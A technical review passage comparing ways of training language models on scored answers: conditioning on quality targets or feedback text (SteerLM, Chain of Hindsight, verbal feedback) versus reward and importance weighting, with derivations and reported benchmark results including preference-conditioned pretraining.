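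NVIDIA's later work addressed this weakness. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) then observed that nothing in the original training explicitly makes answers match the requested attributes. Its revision, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers to each request and uses a KL loss to move the model towards the distribution of answers that the attribute predictor implies. This should make the scores in the prompt more reliable, but it requires the sampling and scoring that the third step of the original method avoided.

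### From tokens to words

A language model has to learn the meaning of a reward token such as $r_5$ from scratch, but it has already learned the meaning of "good" from ordinary text. Two methods from 2023 therefore used ordinary language instead.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a method called Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to convert feedback into a new instruction. Suppose the instruction is "give the correct answer to 17 × 3" and the model answers 41. The trainer keeps the answer but changes the instruction to "give a wrong answer to 17 × 3", so that the answer now follows the instruction, just as the robot arm's miss was relabelled to match a different goal.

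*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024; first version 2023) puts two answers into one training sequence. In one example, the sequence contains a question about how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, then "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and a better one. Other templates use phrases such as "a worse summary" or "you are a helpful assistant". The model learns to write the second answer with the first in its context, so it can learn how they differ. When the model is used after training, the prompt contains only the positive phrase.

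The loss skips the words of feedback:

$$-\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a token of feedback and 1 for a token of an answer. The model therefore learns to respond to "Good:" and never to write it. Since the two answers are often similar, the model could lower its loss by copying the first into the second, so Liu and colleagues hid a random 0 to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens during training. They describe Hindsight Instruction Relabeling as a chain of length one, with a more complicated training process that adds a contrastive loss and an entropy loss to the likelihood.

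*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* describes training models, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, on human comparisons of answers, dialogues and summaries. Seventy-five hired people judged the results. The baselines included PPO and *conditional SFT*, which puts a single feedback label before each answer, much as Quark does.

| Comparison | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Baseline preferred | Tie |
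|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, against conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Summaries, against PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |
| Dialogue, against conditional SFT | 36.8% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, against PPO | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.8% |

The richer wording accounts for little of the method's advantage over conditional SFT. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with only binary feedback and compared the two on summaries. Raters preferred the version with richer wording 15.1 per cent of the time and the binary version 10.6 per cent, and called the other 74.3 per cent ties. Most of the advantage probably came from training the model on two answers together. With small models, the method did slightly worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

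Unlike Quark and SteerLM, Chain of Hindsight needs at least two answers to the same prompt, as DPO does, and its labels "good" and "bad" record which answer was preferred but not by how much. In the same year, Korbak and colleagues conditioned on human preferences during pretraining, using one label per piece of text.

### Written criticism as the condition

A prompt can also contain a whole review instead of a phrase. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) introduced a method called ALT, which used GPT-3.5's comments on dialogue answers. The paper reported that ALT's text was about as fluent as DPO's, whereas the paper's own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model. That version obtained its answers and scores differently from NVIDIA's, so the result is weak evidence against SteerLM itself.

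Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the idea furthest in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They argue against scores because very different answers can receive the same one. A correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8, and only a written comment would preserve the difference.

In the offline stage, a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes an answer $o$ to a prompt $x$, and a reviewer writes a comment $c$ on it. The trainer puts the comment in front of the prompt, between two special markers, and maximises the likelihood of the answer. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the result is

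$$\pi(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{env}}(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{env}}(c \mid x, o')}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the reviewer would write $c$ about that answer. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and the reviewer would write "correct and clear" about A one time in ten and about B nine times in ten. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so a model conditioned on "correct and clear" gives A with probability 0.31 and B with probability 0.69.

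Luo and colleagues show that this distribution also maximises a reinforcement learning objective, reward minus a KL penalty, when the reward is $\log p_{\mathrm{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ and the penalty has strength 1. Imitation with feedback in the prompt and reinforcement learning can therefore, in principle, lead to the same policy. Optimising the objective directly would require the probability of each comment, which nobody can compute for a human reviewer, whereas maximum likelihood needs only examples of comments. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the formula also gives it zero probability, whatever the comment.

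The online stage resembles Quark's loop. The program picks a favourable comment and puts it in the prompt, the model writes answers, the reviewer comments on them, and the model trains on the new comments.

Luo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. They compared their method with filtered SFT, which trains only on correct answers, and with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another. The figures are average accuracy in per cent on five sets of mathematics problems and three tests of general reasoning.

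| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered SFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Written feedback, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Written feedback, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With both stages, written feedback matched the best results from scores. With only the offline stage, it did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers and imitating the rest. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise from training on every answer, including the bad ones. The offline results are the relevant ones for anyone with only a fixed dataset, and on mathematics they show little gain over no training.

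The paper also presents the method as working without verifiers or data filtering, which is only partly true of these experiments. In the offline stage, the researchers kept only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers and took one of each per prompt, which required checking the answers. They also used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to decide which comments counted as favourable.

The model learned to use the comments. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 63.8 per cent before this training. Afterwards, it scored 68.5 per cent when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers with code from 22.7 per cent to 74.3 per cent. Training on bad answers therefore did not stop the model from giving good ones on request, though praise raised its score less than five points above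 the original.

Some comments were harmful in the online stage. When the favourable comments included praise for concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of this praise, and shortened its answers again, while the loss became unstable. Removing comments about length stopped this. Cheaper feedback in the style of a casual user led to a mathematics score 2.5 points lower than feedback in the style of a professional reviewer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that places ALT and Luo and colleagues' method in the same line of work, notes a further risk that models trained in this way learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

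Both kinds of target were still in use in 2026. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses them as baselines for a model conditioned from pretraining onwards. One baseline has a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels in the prompt, and the other has a written instruction. Both train on the same 361,018 conversations.

### The missing combination

By early 2026, most parts of this approach existed, but in separate methods. SteerLM's third step trained offline on graded scores, as did a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2023. Chain of Hindsight and Luo and colleagues' method used feedback in words. Upside-down reinforcement learning included commands for "more than" a given reward. None of these methods trained a language model on a fixed set of scored answers with a minimum score stated in words.

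SteerLM uses an answer of quality 8 only as an example of 8, although it could also serve as an example for a target of at least 7. In May 2026, Li and colleagues expressed such minimum targets in words, such as "a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85", followed by an explanation of the scale. They also tested an interval target in words, "between 0.8 and 0.9", to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the minimum.

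## How does conditioning on quality differ from weighting by it?

Reward-weighted imitation uses an answer's score to weight its loss, while conditioning writes the score into the prompt. With unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution, conditioning on a single fixed target would produce the same model as weighting with the right set of weights. Most practical differences therefore come from limited data and from what a user can still change after training.

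### What each method learns with unlimited data

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of answers in the training data. Conditioning gives each answer a label $g$, such as "at least 0.7", and trains the model to predict the answer from the prompt and the label. Maximum likelihood fits the distribution in the data, which here means the distribution of answers among the examples with that label. By Bayes' rule this is

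$$p(y \mid x, g) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,P(g \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,P(g \mid x, y')}$$

where $P(g \mid x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ gets label $g$. Luo and colleagues' formula for written comments is the same one, with a comment as the label.

Weighting leaves the prompt alone and minimises

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $w(x,y)$ is the weight of the answer. Dividing each product $p(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)$ by their sum $Z(x)$ gives a probability distribution:

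$$p_w(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

The loss then equals $Z(x)$ times the sum of a constant and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, p_\theta)$, so it is lowest when the model matches $p_w$.

The two formulas have the same form, except that one uses $P(g \mid x, y)$ where the other uses $w(x,y)$. Conditioning on a target is therefore equivalent to weighting each answer by the probability that it meets the target. Weighting can also be expressed as conditioning if the weights have an upper limit. A trainer could divide every weight by the largest one, label each answer with probability equal to its scaled weight, and get the weighted distribution by conditioning on the label.

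For a threshold target and a fixed score, the probability that an answer meets the target is 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A model asked for "at least 0.7" therefore has the same optimum as filtered SFT with a cutoff of 0.7. Li and colleagues accept that this is true of their method at any fixed threshold. They argue for it based on how a model trained on several thresholds behaves on new prompts.

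Suppose a dataset contains five equally common answers to one prompt, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the probability of each answer after training to the optimum. The last column is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, a standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples would contain the same information as the weighted ones.

| Training | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean score | Effective answers |
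|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights or target | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Weight equal to the score $r$ | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 0.66 | 3.8 |
| Weight $\exp(r/0.2)$ | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| Target "at least 0.7" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Target "at least 0.9" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Exponential weights and the 0.7 target reach almost the same mean score and use almost the same amount of data. The weighted model still occasionally gives a poor answer, but it favours answers scoring 0.9 over those scoring 0.7, whereas the threshold treats both as equally good.

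### A threshold target as a count

A model trained on threshold targets learns several distributions, one for each threshold. Suppose the thresholds are the five scores themselves. The answer scored 0.9 meets all of them and appears five times in the training set, and the answer scored 0.1 appears once. Averaging the five learned distributions, with each target counted as often as it occurs in training, gives

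$$\frac{\sum_k P(r \ge \tau_k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r \ge \tau_k)}{\sum_k P(r \ge \tau_k \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, n(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, n(x,y')}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th threshold and $n(x,y)$ is the number of thresholds that the answer meets. Averaged over its targets, the model does the same as reward-weighted imitation with $n$ as the weight. The mean score in the example is 0.63. *Goal filtering* means dropping the low thresholds from training. If the trainer drops the three lowest ones here, the mean score rises to 0.83.

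A model whose output does not depend on the target would have the same average. With interval targets, each answer appears once, so a model that failed to learn what the targets mean would do plain imitation and average 0.50. With threshold targets and goal filtering, such a model would average 0.83, compared with 0.90 for one that has learned to follow the highest target. In this example, most of the improvement that threshold targets with goal filtering make over plain imitation would remain even if the target had no effect.

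Qin and Springenberg arrived at the same weighting without targets. In their method, SFT(Q), an answer's reward is the number of quality cutoffs it passes. To train on this reward, they combine one dataset per cutoff, each containing the answers that pass it, so the best answers appear in all of them.

Li and colleagues tested a control, SFT-aug, that is close to weighting by quality. It repeats each answer once for every threshold the answer meets and applies the same filter as training with threshold targets, but leaves the target out of the prompt. Threshold targets beat this control on both toxicity and code, so stating the target helped beyond the effect of repetition.

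### Exponential weights from a KL penalty

Weighting imitation by reward is older than language models. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, used it to train robot controllers. The weight is usually the exponential of the reward, and this choice follows from the objective that PPO and DPO also use, reward minus a KL penalty. Here the penalty keeps the new policy $p'$ close to the distribution of the recorded data:

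$$\max_{p'} \; \sum_y p'(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p'(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

To solve it, define

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ as the sum that makes the probabilities add to 1. Some rearranging turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p'(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

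The first term does not depend on $p'$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $p' = p^*$, so the best policy is $p^*$. By the formula for weighted imitation, a model learns $p^*$ from the recorded answers if each has weight $\exp(r/\beta)$.

$\beta$ determines how far the model may move from the data. In the five-answer example, the mean score is 0.58 with $\beta = 1$, 0.79 with $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.90 with $\beta = 0.05$. At 0.05, the best answer has more than 98 per cent of the total weight, so training with these weights would be close to keeping only that answer and discarding the other four.

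Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced the reward in the exponent with the *advantage*, the amount by which the outcome exceeds what the policy normally achieves in that situation. For a scored answer this gives

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - V(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected score for the prompt. Subtracting the same number from every answer to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which disappears when $Z(x)$ normalises them. With unlimited data and capacity, the two kinds of weights lead to the same model. With a real model they don't, because $Z(x)$ also determines how strongly each prompt influences the shared parameters.

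*Offline RL by reward-weighted fine-tuning for conversation optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies reward weighting to conversations. Each recorded conversation is one trajectory with one reward, so a good outcome increases the weight of every turn, including any clumsy ones. Li and colleagues note that the method, Swift, works only for conversations with a fixed number of turns, whereas a quality target can be placed before any prompt.

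### Importance weighting, where the score drops out

Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), whose weights come from probabilities and contain no score. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a form of reward weighting, which it resembles.

The derivation starts from the expected reward $J(\theta)$ of the model's own answers. To estimate it from answers that a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produced, each answer has to count in proportion to how much more often the model would give it:

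$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

The prompt $x$ is left out to keep the formula short. The equality requires the reference policy to give some probability to every answer that the model might give. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Putting the probability ratio in place of $u$ gives, for rewards that are never negative,

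$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(y)\,\log p_\theta(y)\big] + C$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The right-hand side is weighted imitation with the reward itself as the weight. If the reward is 1 for answers above a cutoff and 0 for the rest, it is filtered SFT. Both methods therefore raise a lower bound on the expected reward.

The bound is exact when the model matches the reference policy and loosens as training moves them apart. If the model has made a good answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, that answer's ratio in the true objective is 10, but the bound replaces it with $1 + \log 10$, about 3.3.

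To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce a third distribution $q$. They split the ratio into $q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p_\theta/q$ and apply the inequality only to the second part:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\,\log p_\theta(y)\right] + C'$$

This bound is exact when $q$ equals the current model, so a slightly older copy of the model serves as $q$. With a reward of 0 or 1, the training set is the filtered set, and each answer $y$ in it has weight $q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$.

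In iw-SFT, the score determines only whether an answer enters the training set. Among answers above the cutoff, one scored 0.81 can have a larger weight than one scored 0.97. A second version, iw-SFT(Q), uses the joined datasets of SFT(Q), so better answers appear more often, but the weight on each copy is still a ratio of probabilities.

The paper illustrates the benefit with two levers. The left one gives a reward half the time and the right one always does, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. Filtering keeps only the successes, which include twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so SFT learns to pull left a third of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. Importance weighting then increases the weight of right pulls, because the model already makes them more often than the reference policy did. If every round of training reached its optimum before the copy was updated,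 the share of left pulls would fall from 1/3 to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17.

This works because the levers' rewards are random. If an answer always gets the same score, filtering has already removed the failures, and the formula cannot improve the optimum further. Any benefit from importance weighting must then come from its effect on the course of training.

It also risks extreme weights, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, the answer's weight rises about 21,000-fold. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip the ratios and shrink their logarithms.

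### Results for iw-SFT

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. Ordinary SFT on this data scored 56.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and iw-SFT scored 66.7. Ordinary SFT scored 60.6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 94.4 on MATH500, while iw-SFT scored 64.1 and 94.8. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain is three more correct answers.

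All 1,000 solutions counted as good, so this experiment did not test graded scores. It also departed from the derivation by using the model about to be trained as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the solutions came from a Gemini model whose parameters are not public. The ratios therefore measured how far training had moved the model from its starting point.

The experiments on simulated robots did use scores. Qin and Springenberg kept the top 10 per cent of recorded runs and set cutoffs at the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles. On three robots with varied data, SFT on the filtered runs averaged 57.6, SFT(Q) 63.5 and iw-SFT(Q) 67.2, while Conservative Q-learning averaged 72.6. Repeating the better runs accounted for more of the gain than the probability ratios did. On runs from expert policies, all three supervised methods averaged about 104.

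The gain was larger on a kitchen task with few good demonstrations. The researchers first trained a policy on mostly incomplete runs, then fine-tuned it on a small set of the best ones. SFT scored 45.6, SFT(Q) 58.2 and iw-SFT(Q) 61.8, close to the 62.5 from imitating the complete demonstrations.

Other researchers have had less success with importance weighting. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own approach, which applies PPO's clipping rule to SFT with a limit of 28 per cent. Importance weighting scored 17.6 on the 2024 AIME and 43.9 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the clipped method scored 22.5 and 71.3. However, they weighted each token separately instead of the whole answer. In Qin and Springenberg's own experiments, that change lowered scores by about three points on both AIME and GPQA Diamond, so it could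 explain part of the gap on AIME but probably not the 27-point gap on IFEval.

Wu and colleagues found that iw-SFT sometimes did worse than ordinary SFT. With the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, iw-SFT scored 5.1 on MATH500, compared with 8.7 for ordinary SFT. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, iw-SFT also scored lower than ordinary SFT on the Minerva Math problems.

Wu and colleagues were testing it against their own method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. They interpret SFT as reinforcement learning in which the reward for reproducing the recorded answer exactly is divided by the model's probability of that answer, an equivalence that *GFT* (2026) also derives. Very unlikely answers therefore produce very large updates, and multiplying by the probability cancels the division.

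These weights can reinforce themselves. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that Dynamic Fine-Tuning fits the same bound as iw-SFT with a particular choice of $q$. As training goes on, the weight concentrates on answers to which the model already assigns high probability, which raises their probability further.

On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, the method scored 29.2 per cent, below the untuned model's 31.4. Adding a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point raised the score to 42.0. On mathematics, with a different model, the method scored 27.8 without the penalty, against 16.7 for SFT. Weights made from the model's own probabilities therefore seem to need some constraint, and how much seems to depend on the task. Reward weights do not have this feedback between model and weights, because the scores are fixed before training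 starts.

### What the user can change, and what the parameters share

A weighted model learns one distribution, so a developer who trains with $\beta = 0.2$ and then wants a stricter or looser preference for quality has to train again. A conditioned model learns a distribution for every target, so a developer who can score new answers can train it once, try several targets on held-out prompts and keep the one that works best.

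Conditioning requires the user to choose a quality target, a decision that weighting avoids because a weighted model takes an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues criticise Hu and colleagues' 2023 method because it is unclear which reward to request when using the model. Threshold targets make the choice easier, since the highest threshold in the training data is an obvious default.

Conditioning also makes more use of poor answers than weighting does. Under the weight $\exp(r/0.2)$, the answer scored 0.1 has about one fifty-fifth of the influence of the answer scored 0.9. With interval targets, the two have equal influence on the parameters, even though only one of them demonstrates what the user will request. Most of what a model needs for a good answer, such as grammar and keeping to the topic, is the same at every quality level, so poor answers can still help the model write good ones.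 Quark lost fluency when it trained on only the best fifth of answers, which is consistent with this. However, learning from poor answers uses some of the model's capacity, as Emmons and colleagues pointed out.

The amount of sharing depends on the kind of target. By default, Li and colleagues divide answers into five bands of equal size and keep only the thresholds above the median, which are at the 60th and 80th percentiles. Answers in the lowest three bands meet neither threshold, so they drop out of training. Sharing is then limited to the top two bands, which makes the best-performing form of the method closer to filtered SFT than the general description of goal-conditioned learning suggests. The training set is 60 per cent of its original size, with the top fifth of answers appearing twice. Without the filter, it would be three times its original size.

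Weighting by score adds almost no compute or memory to SFT, and neither does conditioning on a target, apart from the longer prompt and any repeated answers. However, iw-SFT needs a reference model in memory to compute its ratios, which Wu and colleagues consider a drawback.

### When a high score means an easy prompt

A single cutoff for all prompts favours the easy ones, and neither conditioning nor weighting avoids this. Suppose half the prompts in a toxicity dataset are neutral and get answers scored 0.8 or 0.9, where higher means less toxic. The other half are provocative and get answers scored 0.3 or 0.6. A cutoff of 0.7 selects every answer to a neutral prompt and none to a provocative one. The training data then contain no example of meeting the target on a provocative prompt, and the cutoff doesn't distinguish answers scored 0.6 from those scored 0.3.

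This would matter less if every prompt had unlimited answers. The formulas for both methods are conditional on the prompt, so they compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, and even a provocative prompt would have some that reached 0.7. When the log has only one answer per prompt, the model has to learn from neutral prompts what a high target means for a provocative one.

Exponential weights work somewhat better in this example. With $\beta = 0.2$, an answer scored 0.6 has 4.5 times the weight of one scored 0.3, so the model still learns which kind of answer to a provocative prompt is better. But answers to neutral prompts have, on average, about six times the weight of answers to provocative ones, so training concentrates on the neutral prompts, which need it least.

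Advantage weighting corrects the imbalance. The average score is 0.85 for the neutral prompts and 0.45 for the provocative ones. Subtracting these averages gives the two groups average weights of 1.03 and 1.29. A trainer could correct targets the same way, by subtracting the expected score before sorting answers into bands, so that a high target would mean "better than usual for a prompt like this". With one answer per prompt, a separate model has to predict the expected score from the prompt. That model can learn from the existing log, but its errors would affect every target.

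Li and colleagues make no such correction and use one set of thresholds for the whole training set. The problem is probably most serious for their toxicity data, where each prompt has one answer and some prompts lead to much more toxic text than others. In the shopping data, a rating of 5 from a generous customer counts the same as a 5 from a strict one. The problem is smaller for the code data, where the score compares each program's speed with that of reference solutions to the same task.

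To account for prompt difficulty, *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains on one expert solution per problem and weights it by how often the model currently fails that problem. Before each update, the model attempts the problem twice. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both succeed. Because the weight depends only on the problem, it would not change which solution a model of unlimited capacity learns, only the order and emphasis of training.

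The weights made a difference for small models. After training on 10,000 mathematics questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.4 per cent on MATH-500 with these weights and 52.2 with ordinary SFT. The untuned model had scored 56.4, so most of the advantage over ordinary SFT came from avoiding the damage it did. GRPO, which used eight attempts per problem instead of two, reached 59.4. The weighting method needs a program that can check new answers, so it cannot correct for difficulty in a fixed log.

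## What did earlier trials of conditioning against weighting find?

With unlimited data, conditioning on a quality target and training with the right set of weights lead to the same model, so only experiments can show which method makes better use of a real dataset. Three papers from 2023 compared language models trained both ways on the same text, and conditioning did better in each. The margins probably overstate the difference, because two of the papers used weights so mild that the worst text counted more than a third as much as the best.

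### Pretraining on scored text

The broadest comparison concerned *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They set three tasks, and in each a program scored short segments of the training text:

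- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic, in 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection.
- **Personal data.** A detector called Scrubadub counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character, in documents from the same collection.
- **Python style.** A checker counted violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide, per character in each line of 1.5 million code files.

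Plain likelihood training did not use the scores. Filtering dropped whole documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest to fill the same token budget. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the tokens in bad segments. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weighted each segment by an exponential function of its reward, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) used the segment's advantage instead.

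The sixth method, conditional training, put one of two control tokens, "good" or "bad", before every sentence or line of code. For a document with segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ and labels $c^1, \dots, c^n$, it maximises

$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The labels are part of the text here, so the model also learns to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad. Leaving a random 1 per cent of segments unlabelled slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, the researchers put "good" at the start and stopped the model from producing "bad".

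They measured misbehaviour by sampling 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaging their scores from the scoring program used in training. To measure lost capability, they estimated $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$ from 4,096 texts written by GPT-3, a far larger model, or, for code, by OpenAI's Codex. A low value means that the small model gives high probability to the strong model's texts. This measure favours plain training, since GPT-3 was trained the same way.

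Plain training produced an average toxicity of 0.0141 and conditional training 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Korbak and colleagues plotted most of the other scores without listing them, but they describe the ranking. Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest misbehaviour on every task and beat conditional training on Python style, but it lost more capability than any other method on personal data and Python style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but made little difference on the other two tasks. RWR and AWR reduced misbehaviour only slightly and lost a good deal of capability.

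Korbak and colleagues favoured conditional training because it was the only method on the *Pareto frontier* in all three tasks, meaning no other method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They attribute this to the model learning from all the text, including the bad parts, without learning to produce bad text by default.

They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight tests of language understanding from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. A network with random starting parameters and no pretraining scored 53.4.

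| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Control tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

On the toxicity data, plain pretraining raised the random network's score by almost 19 points, while RWR raised it by less than 5. On the personal data, AWR scored about the same as control tokens. Both weighting methods matched or beat control tokens on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Weighting therefore did as well as control tokens on some capability tests, but it was always far less effective at reducing misbehaviour.

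Adversarial prompts widened the gap between plain and conditional training. For ten rounds, the researchers had OpenAI's InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad text, using successful earlier prompts as examples. The most effective prompts drew answers with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the plainly trained model and 0.16 from the conditional one. The average was only 0.008 with unlikelihood training, but that method was the least robust of all on personal data. Every model's score was still getting worse after ten rounds.

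### Were the weights strong enough?

The paper's settings may explain why weighting removed so little bad text. On toxicity, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity, so it ran from −1 to 0, and RWR used the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta = 1$. A sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 therefore has a weight of 0.37, and one with a probability of 0 has a weight of 1. On personal data, $\beta$ was 10. A 50-character sentence with one phone number has a reward of −0.02 and so a weight of 0.998. If training followed the printed formula, RWR on this task was almost the same as plain training.

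The experiment compared weak weights with much stricter labels. On personal data and Python style, "good" meant no violation at all, so a single phone number was enough to change a sentence's label. However, Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ by comparing several settings, so stronger weights may have reduced capability too much to be worth using.

Batch size, the number of examples in each update, may explain some of the lost capability. On toxicity, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024, whereas the other methods used 64. With the same number of tokens, the weighted models had a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, all six methods used batches of 64, and their GLUE scores were close together. The researchers chose the batch sizes by training loss, but the difference makes the toxicity scores for weighting hard to interpret.

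The comparison with filtering was also uneven, because filtering removed or kept whole documents while the labels applied to single sentences. A footnote in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this "an unfortunate mismatch". Filtering whole documents discards clean sentences along with toxic ones. As *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out, quality filtering also changes the mixture of sources, which could account for some of the lost capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that works on individual tokens, but reports that randomly wrong labels make filtering substantially worse.

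### Feedback from the start or afterwards

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether they could add feedback after a model had already learned from unlabelled text. They trained models without the scores for 50 or 90 per cent of the token budget, then used the scores for the rest. On personal data, models ended with 0.0013 detected items per character when conditional training ran from the start, 0.0018 when it began halfway, and 0.0023 when it began at 90 per cent. (The paper gives the length of that last run as 3.3 billion tokens, evidently a slip for 0.33 billion.) A fine-tuned model leaked as much after one round of adversarial prompts as the model trained with labels throughout did after ten.

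This is a warning for any method that introduces quality targets in fine-tuning, especially because ordinary fine-tuning is much shorter than either of these runs. It typically takes between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent of the training budget, according to Korbak and colleagues.

Adding new control tokens to a trained model also made its behaviour and general ability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of training, about a third of the shorter run. A target written in ordinary words would probably avoid much of this decline.

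### A reward in the prompt of a chat model

Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) made a similar comparison in fine-tuning in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, using a much larger model with eight billion parameters. They first ran ordinary SFT on about 100,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 answers drawn from the SFT data and the comparisons. They rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

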